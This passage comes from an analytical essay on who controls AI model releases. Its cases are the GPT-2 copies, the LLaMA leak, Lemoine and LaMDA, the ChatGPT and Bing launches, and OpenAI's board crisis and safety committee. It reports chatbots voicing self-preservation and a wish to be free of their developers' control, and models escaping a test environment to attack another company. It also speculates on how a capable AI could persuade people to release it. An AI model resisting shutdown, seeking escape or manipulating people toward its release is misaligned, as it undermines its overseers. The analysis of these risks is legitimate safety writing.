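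The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, saw no point in waiting. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modeling could replicate GPT-2, many others could too, and that researchers could use such models to detect machine-written text. The students had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no reply, but never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer toward a chosen style or subject. The company consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum, but not OpenAI's policy team.

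Google had helped make these copies possible. The Grover team, the Brown students and Salesforce all trained on its cloud computers, which used its own specialized chips. Google had no particular interest in GPT-2, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that it wanted more published research using its chips, because companies building on that research would have to pay to use them. He and Cohen received about $500,000 worth of free computing, most of which they said they wasted on experiments. They estimated that training one such model cost $50,000, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Google's team was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly.

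### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used free computing from Google. He suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed, and told Shevlane that GPT-2's reputation for being dangerous had made copying it more attractive.

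OpenAI called Leahy almost immediately. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public and described Russian disinformation campaigns. Leahy found Clark respectful and came away somewhat more worried, but still inclined to publish.

Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Shlegeris told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether AI researchers learned to respect each other's caution before they built something truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm. Six days after his announcement, he published an essay saying he would not release the model.

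Leahy could have released his copy of GPT-2 and had announced that he would, but other people persuaded him not to. Their success depended on favorable circumstances. Leahy had asked for counterarguments, and a comment under *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of the case named after his essay, reports that Shlegeris would not have contacted him if Leahy had not gone public. Another commenter thought Leahy listened partly because important people treated him with respect. He also gave up little by holding back, since his copy had turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had already published.

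*The Hacker Learns to Trust* presents the episode as a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse, and Leahy did share his reasoning before acting alone. But anyone with a good copy could release it, so OpenAI needed all of them to hold back. The Brown students published their model about two months after Leahy decided to withhold his.

### How much time the refusal bought

Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed public access to a model similar to the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. The Brown students' version appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. It was slightly worse than the original on most standard tests but better than anything OpenAI had published. OpenAI withheld the full model for another eleven weeks, although anyone could already download a near equivalent.

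The delay would probably have been longer if OpenAI had revealed less. Leahy said the code it published was about 80% of what he needed, and the accompanying paper explained the method. The model's size also gave it some protection, because students could not easily have paid for the computing themselves. That protection weakens as training gets cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes software that could train a model the size of GPT-2's smallest version from scratch for $20.

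It is hard to say what harm those months prevented. The shortage of known misuse could mean that caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark compared the problem to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

### LLaMA and its approved recipients

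Others had to build their own copy of GPT-2, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, handed out copies of its LLaMA model in 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how the model spread. On 24 February, Meta offered it to researchers in universities, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, anyone could get the weights through 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users posted copies on other sites, and Meta asked for those copies to be removed. One person got the largest version running on a single data-center chip, and another ran a smaller one on a laptop.

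This was meant to be limited access, but each recipient had a complete copy of the weights, so anyone Meta approved could release the model to the world. Suppose each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, on purpose, as a joke or by losing control of an account. The chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four recipients and 63% with 100. OpenAI had four research partners for GPT-2, each under contract. Two US senators later asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them.

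In their letter, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called the outcome regrettable but predictable, and asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own computers and letting researchers use it remotely. They also doubted that "leak" was quite the right word, since Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success. His statement suggests that Meta had less reason than OpenAI to guard its weights closely, though it doesn't show that Meta wanted them to get out.

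In its statement for Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the LLaMA leak and defended sharing models with researchers. A model can also leak when its developer hosts it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

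### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release argue that a company and its chosen partners will miss faults that a wider group would find. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports this as a common view among researchers who want generative AI opened to scrutiny. Hawley and Blumenthal accepted much of this argument even while criticizing Meta. They wrote that outsiders with the full model can run kinds of tests that closed systems don't readily allow, and that more people can then help fix the faults they find.

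The GPT-2 case partly supports this. Zellers' team showed that a model built to write fake news could also be adapted to detect it. An academic researcher whom Shevlane interviewed replied that nobody would expect wide access to early nuclear technology to have produced good defenses against nuclear weapons. A doctoral student pointed out that open study reveals whether people can misuse a model only after they already have it. The developer cannot then recall their copies to correct them. Scrutiny is therefore most useful when researchers can study a model before everyone has it, as OpenAI's partners did, though the company then chooses the researchers.

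If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who may study them, what to charge and which uses to forbid. Hawley and Blumenthal warned that this could entrench large technology firms and stifle competition. Better security inside those firms does not address this concern, because the same people stay in control. Open weights take some of that control away from the companies, but they also take power away from everyone who might want to restrain a model later, including governments and the public.

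### When companies publish on purpose

After LLaMA, several developers deliberately published strong models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so open release did not undercut its revenue as it would for companies that relied on selling access. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later, he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence.

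In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, under a license that allowed commercial use. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer the previous year that keeping a model closed gives a company only a short-lived advantage. He also thought publishing helped a company attract talented people.

In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that releasing it would add little to the biological risk from existing open models. This test is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved.

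### How far open models lag behind

One developer's refusal to release a model achieves less as more developers publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That is at the short end of the delay Shevlane estimated for GPT-2. If that gap held for a model that its developer refused to release, a similar one would be free to download about four months later.

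However, a company can't tell from an average lag exactly how long its own refusal will stay effective. Competitors can learn from a closed model that is on sale by studying its answers or training on them, but they can't do this if the developer keeps the model to itself. A withheld model may therefore stay ahead for longer than the average suggests. But another company may already be close to the same result.

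Critics also object that such estimates rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, so an open model may match a closed one on them and still be much worse at, say, breaking into a well-defended network. Even if open models lag by four months in general, they could be further behind in the skills that matter most for safety.

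The GPT-2 copies show that size is a rough measure of ability and can mislead in both directions. Leahy's copy had as many parameters as the full GPT-2 but performed worse than the smallest version. Grover was about the same size as GPT-2 but better at writing fake news, so comparing the two by size would have underestimated it. For a company worried about hacking, the relevant figure is how long open models take to match its own models at hacking.

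## LaMDA and ChatGPT: one persuaded engineer and one competitor's launch

OpenAI could hold back GPT-2 only until other groups had copies. Google was in a similar position in 2022 with LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), its system for building chatbots, which it had announced the year before and kept largely to itself. In June a Google engineer who had spent months talking to LaMDA said publicly that it was a person, and Google dismissed the engineer. In November OpenAI put a rival chatbot, ChatGPT, online for anyone to use, and Google responded by offering the public a version of LaMDA.

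### The engineer who believed LaMDA

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organization. In the fall of 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that Lemoine noticed the chatbot talking about its rights and personhood during conversations about religion, and decided to press further.

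One exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics especially impressed Lemoine. The law requires robots to protect their own existence unless this conflicts with human orders or human safety, and Lemoine said it had always sounded to him like a recipe for slaves. LaMDA asked him how a butler differs from a slave. When he replied that a butler gets paid, LaMDA answered that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that LaMDA understood its own needs, and the exchange changed his mind about the law.

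In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document with excerpts from his conversations with LaMDA, and in June he published an edited transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). In it, LaMDA says that it wants everyone to understand that it is a person and that feeling trapped and alone makes it sad. It also says that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me" and that it doesn't want to be "an expendable tool". *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) lists other wishes that Lemoine reported: that researchers seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, that Google treat it as an employee, and that it learn transcendental meditation. In a blog post that SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes, Lemoine wrote that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and that he was puzzled by how strongly Google resisted.

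None of LaMDA's output here was a request for release. If Google had needed LaMDA's consent for every experiment, it would have been less free to develop and sell the model.

The transcript is also poor evidence that LaMDA wanted anything. Near the start, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. Later he tells it that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person. A language model continues a conversation plausibly, and these prompts made the plausible answer very clear. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, which may well be right, but the same explanation fits his own transcript.

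Lemoine acted on his belief that LaMDA was sentient by inviting a lawyer to his home to talk to it. He later insisted that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and had chosen to retain this one. *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his claim that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings. Google denied this. Lemoine said the lawyer later backed off for fear of losing his license. Lemoine also spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it, but nobody replied. Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) reports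 that Google dismissed him on 22 July.

An ally like Lemoine would be useful to an AI that did want to get out. He brought in a lawyer, took LaMDA's case to the press and to Congress, and lost his job over it. However, he could publish only LaMDA's words. He had no authority to release the model, and there is no sign that he had a copy of its weights.

Two people with more power than the engineer, Google vice president Blaise Aguera y Arcas and head of Responsible Innovation Jen Gennai, looked at his evidence and dismissed his claims. Aguera y Arcas wrote in *The Economist* that week that, when talking to LaMDA, he had felt the ground shift under his feet and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. He still did not conclude that LaMDA was a person to whom Google owed anything.

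Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* cites a *New York Times* report that hundreds of other Google employees had talked to LaMDA and come to a different conclusion from Lemoine's. Google let many people talk to LaMDA but gave very few of them a say in its release. If any one of them could have released it, persuading Lemoine would have been enough.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

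Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Tiku that other organizations had already released similar language models, but that Google was taking "a restrained, careful approach" because of concerns about fairness and factual accuracy. In a paper on LaMDA that January, Google's researchers had warned that people might share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human, even when they know it isn't human, and that someone could use such a system to spread misinformation in a particular person's style. When Google dismissed Lemoine, it said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

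Google always meant to release LaMDA eventually. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2021 that he planned to build it into products from Search to the Google Assistant. In August 2022 Google let some people in the United States try a few narrow LaMDA demonstrations, including one in which the chatbot talked only about dogs. Google had announced these in May, before Lemoine went public, so they were not a concession to him.

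Google also had a lot of money at stake. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, puts Google's share of the search market above 90% and search at about 60% of the company's revenue. A chatbot that answers questions directly might give people less reason to click on advertisements, and wrong answers might make them trust Google less. Google may have been protecting its advertising business, but that is an inference from its incentives. The nearest thing to direct evidence is CNBC's report of a December 2022 staff meeting at which Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup and had to move more conservatively.

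Pichai gave a similar explanation more than three years later, in an interview covered by The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said LaMDA still gave answers that might be dangerous or inconsistent, and had not been trained enough on people's ratings of its answers. He mentioned Lemoine as evidence of how sophisticated Google's chatbot already was. This matches what Google said in 2022 about accuracy. But Pichai was explaining why a much smaller company had launched first, and it is more comfortable for a chief executive to say that Google chose to wait than to say that it misjudged the market.

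### OpenAI's decision to launch

According to Kahn, an OpenAI team began building ChatGPT in early 2022 to improve the company's language models, because conversations with people would provide constant feedback for training. Early testers didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make specialist chatbots for professionals, but lacked the right data. It decided to let the public use the general chatbot instead. Its president, Greg Brockman, described this as almost a "Hail Mary" and admitted that he had not known whether it would work.

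*The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI executives told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, and that ChatGPT appeared 13 days later. OpenAI had been preparing a more powerful model, GPT-4, for early 2023, but some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before then. *The Atlantic* later reported that the rumored rival was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

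OpenAI's staff gave other reasons on the record. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company regarded ChatGPT as a "research preview". It would show people a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and their feedback would help OpenAI fix its flaws. *'Didn't think it would be a phenomenon'* (Adhikary, 2023) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled in May 2023 that opinions inside the company had differed but that "we wanted to release it because we thought it was good". OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

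These motives can all be genuine, but fear of a rival best explains why OpenAI gave its staff a two-week deadline. OpenAI could have collected feedback on a good chatbot just as easily in January as in November. The anonymous accounts are therefore plausible, even though nobody at OpenAI confirmed them publicly at the time.

Only a few people made the decision to launch ChatGPT. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that the board did not hear of the launch in advance and that one director learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch either, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2023). Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

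ChatGPT had a million users within five days. By January 2023 it had 100 million, by one estimate cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Altman said that month that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. OpenAI's executives had approved what they thought was an experiment, but within two months it would have been very hard to withdraw.

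### A rival that was holding back

Anthropic, the competitor OpenAI may have been worried about, had decided to wait. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic held it back because a release might start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei estimates that the world "gained a few months" and says Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

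Anthropic's story flatters the company, but there is earlier support for it. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

Three companies therefore had a working chatbot in the fall of 2022, and each could release its own without asking the others. Google and Anthropic waited, for different reasons, while OpenAI released ChatGPT. This resembles the any-one rule, with the added difficulty that OpenAI apparently could not see that Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic could have told OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had to believe a competitor.

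ChatGPT's launch also removed much of other companies' reason to hold back. In Amodei's account, Anthropic felt free to release Claude once the race had started anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* dates Claude's launch to 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's, and the launch of Google's chatbot, Bard, to 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's.

### Google's code red

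In December 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that Pichai had reassigned teams to work on AI products. Quartz reported that the company gave one team 100 days to build a competitor. In January the *Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google had also set up a faster review process, which it called the "green lane". ChatGPT's popularity increased the commercial risk of delaying a release, but it was no evidence that LaMDA had become more accurate or less likely to mislead people.

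Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft was due to present its own chatbot. In an advertisement, one of Bard's answers included the false statement that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters reported the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8%, which took about $100 billion off its value.

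Investors may have been reacting to the error, to a product event Google held in Paris the same day, or to a fear that Microsoft was ahead. A reaction to the error would give a company reason to test more carefully, while a reaction to Microsoft's lead would give it reason to hurry. Google went ahead with the release, and on 21 March it opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list.

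Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the system Lemoine had tried to speak for. The public could talk to it nine months after Google put him on leave, but his campaign had nothing to do with the release. Some Google employees had argued against the launch. Bloomberg reported in April that one of them had called Bard a "pathological liar" during internal tests, and that Gennai had overruled reviewers on her team who said it was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. By both accounts, the reviewers could not stop the launch.

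### Microsoft's chatbot and its limits

Microsoft had much less to lose in search than Google and more to gain. Its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market, according to Kahn. Microsoft had also committed $13 billion to OpenAI, up to $10 billion of it in January 2023. On 7 February it unveiled a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Neuron Makers' *Code Red* recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that day that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

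Within days, early users were posting conversations in which the chatbot was hostile. It insisted to one person that the year was still 2022 and accused him of being unreasonable. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. When he asked about its hidden desires, it wrote that it was tired of the Bing team controlling it and wanted to be free.

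These words were closer to a request for release than anything in Lemoine's transcript. Microsoft responded on 17 February, ten days after the launch, by limiting users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, because long conversations seemed to confuse the model. It kept the chatbot online. By its own count, 71% of users' ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive.

The chatbot's plea to be free had led Microsoft to restrict it. Four days later, on 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day because many users had asked for longer chats, and said it intended to raise them further. On 8 March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users.

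Lemoine was among the critics. He said following the news about Microsoft's chatbot felt like "watching the train wreck happen in real time" (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*). He thought the technology was too experimental to release. He had come to believe that LaMDA was a person, but that had not made him want companies to put such systems on the market.

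### How far LaMDA's weakness explains the outcome

Lemoine's failure is little evidence of how well a capable AI could persuade people to release it, so persuasion may still matter alongside demand. LaMDA was a weak system by later standards, and nothing suggests that it was trying to get out. It talked to whoever opened the chat window and fitted its answers to their questions. A capable AI that wanted its freedom would choose more carefully whom to approach. It might ignore the tester and approach a vice president who was already worried about Google's position, and it might talk to him about market share rather than its feelings.

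LaMDA's weakness makes the case more worrying in one respect, because it persuaded a professional tester who knew how it worked without any plan to do so. Suppose 300 people had talked to it and one came to believe it. At that rate, a group of five people with the power to release it would include a believer about 1.7% of the time. Executives may be harder to persuade than Lemoine, who said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist. Still, a few colleagues with similar religious beliefs and real authority would have made Google's position much less secure.

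The objection is weaker against the ChatGPT half of the comparison. Google's executives changed course because millions of people were using ChatGPT, not because it had argued with them. That would have happened whatever the model wanted, even if it wanted nothing. A more capable system would presumably attract more customers and put more pressure on rivals. If it also wanted to be released, it could be useful and wait for a company to release it.

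A better reason for caution is that in 2022 and early 2023 the companies were mostly worried about false answers, offensive remarks and embarrassment. They accepted more of these to keep up with a competitor, but they might behave differently if their own tests showed that a model could cause a disaster.

Persuasion is also harder to tell apart from demand among users than among executives. The people who asked Microsoft for longer chats had been talking to the chatbot, and they wanted more because of its answers. They resemble the visitors in Feynman's story, who came out of the box with something valuable and then asked for the AI to have a little more freedom.

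## OpenAI's board in November 2023: formal power that could not be used

OpenAI's executives launched ChatGPT without telling the board, which legally controlled the company. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to maximize investors' returns, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive at any time. No other leading developer had come closer to appointing a gatekeeper. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

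### How the board controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped what investors and staff could earn from the subsidiary, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft's investment never gave it a voting seat on the board.

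The board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis. A majority of directors could add or remove members. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority was four, so removing Altman over his and Brockman's opposition required the votes of all four other directors.

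The gatekeeper in the AI-box game decides directly whether to release the AI. OpenAI's board could dismiss a chief executive who released something it opposed, but that was a drastic way to control a product, and it helped only if the directors knew what the company was about to release.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. OpenAI (2023) gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and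 her team, according to O'Brien (2023).

On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's financial or safety practices. This reassured customers but left employees without a reason to accept the decision.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and the talks failed. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was trying to get him reinstated. During the crisis, he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

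By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence against Altman. Neither of the two chief executives the board had appointed in three days would simply carry out its decision.

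Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman did not regain a seat until March 2024.

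### Why the board gave way

The directors could legally have refused to leave. According to the employees' letter, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This is a coherent position for a gatekeeper, since closing a company that has become dangerous is one way to stop it from releasing its AI. But Microsoft's offer meant that closing OpenAI would have achieved very little, because most of the staff would have built the same systems at a company whose directors answer to shareholders. That Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. The board was in much the same position as OpenAI had been with GPT-2 once other groups had their own copies.

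Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. A mass move to Microsoft would presumably have made OpenAI shares worth much less, so employees stood to lose money if their threat to leave failed and they followed through on it.

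No one can say how many employees signed for the money. They may also have signed because the board had not explained Altman's dismissal, because they were loyal to him, or because nearly all their colleagues were signing. Murati's position suggests that even people who shared the board's complaint could oppose its decision. In 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk argued that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. She had still wanted him to stay, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

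The board also made mistakes that a better-prepared one might have avoided. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to review the dismissal, found that the old board had acted quickly, warned none of the people whose support it needed and given Altman no chance to answer its concerns. The old board had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. The directors might have done better with a documented case and a successor who had already agreed to serve. But they would still have needed most of the staff to stay, and Microsoft could have made its offer anyway.

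Nobody has reported that anything an AI said influenced the directors, the employees or Microsoft.

### What the directors knew about releases

Toner, then a director, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She had said so in a 2024 podcast before testifying for the trial. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed", Robertson and Lopatto report. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner's account supports hers on the lack of communication.

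OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models before either company released them. Keach Hagey writes in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, drawn from her biography of Altman, that in late 2022 he told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Hagey writes, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody mentioned this at a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and one of them heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out.

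After *The New York Times* reported the claim in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had included results from an early version in a small test. Microsoft had the model and could run it whether or not the joint board had met, so it resembled a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's most elaborate variant, who can break the unanimity rule alone.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the joint board at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that the model itself had not been a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Shlegeris had used almost the same argument to persuade Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2.

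### The dismissal was not a vote on a release

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The evidence is therefore against the interpretation that the board tried to stop a dangerous model and the company overruled it.

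The new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached that conclusion. But the directors who voted to dismiss Altman gave a similar reason, testifying that they removed him for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of them has said that the board was trying to block a particular model.

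Still, the directors could not act as gatekeepers for any model if they could not believe what Altman told them. They worked part-time and depended on him to tell them what the company was building and whether it had passed its safety reviews. Employees and a large investor were together able to overrule the board on its most important decision. They might have reacted differently to a narrower one, such as a three-month delay for a model that had failed a safety test, because employees have much less reason to resign over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

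### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI has since created a body for decisions of that kind. In May 2024 its board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September Altman left the committee, and it became an oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reports that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

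Investors were meanwhile pressing OpenAI to become a more conventional company. One group invested $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It held 26% of the shares at the time of the change, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former staff held the remaining 47%.

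The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. When directors decide on safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information, which should include notice of launches if the company complies.

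In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held back a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. At the trial the following May, he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging but notes that the public does not know which models were involved or why.

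These delays are the only confirmed uses of the committee's power. They show that it has some, but not what would happen if the company objected. Executives probably lose little from a delay they accept without argument, whereas the board failed in 2023 when its decision threatened billions of dollars and most employees' jobs.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to do its work. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but those people work for the company the committee is supposed to oversee. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures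 to contain the models.

The committee's independence is another concern. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are major OpenAI customers. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and the committee. He and Kolter are only observers on the company's board, but the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

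The foundation also has far more to lose than the outside directors of 2023, who held no equity. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would have about $20 billion less to spend on charity. Directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' profits in such a decision, but they could tell themselves that this money serves the mission.

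OpenAI has described the committee's role only vaguely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. OpenAI presented the decision to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra as its own, and has not said whether the committee asked for it.

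## GPT-4o: a model shaped and brought back by its users

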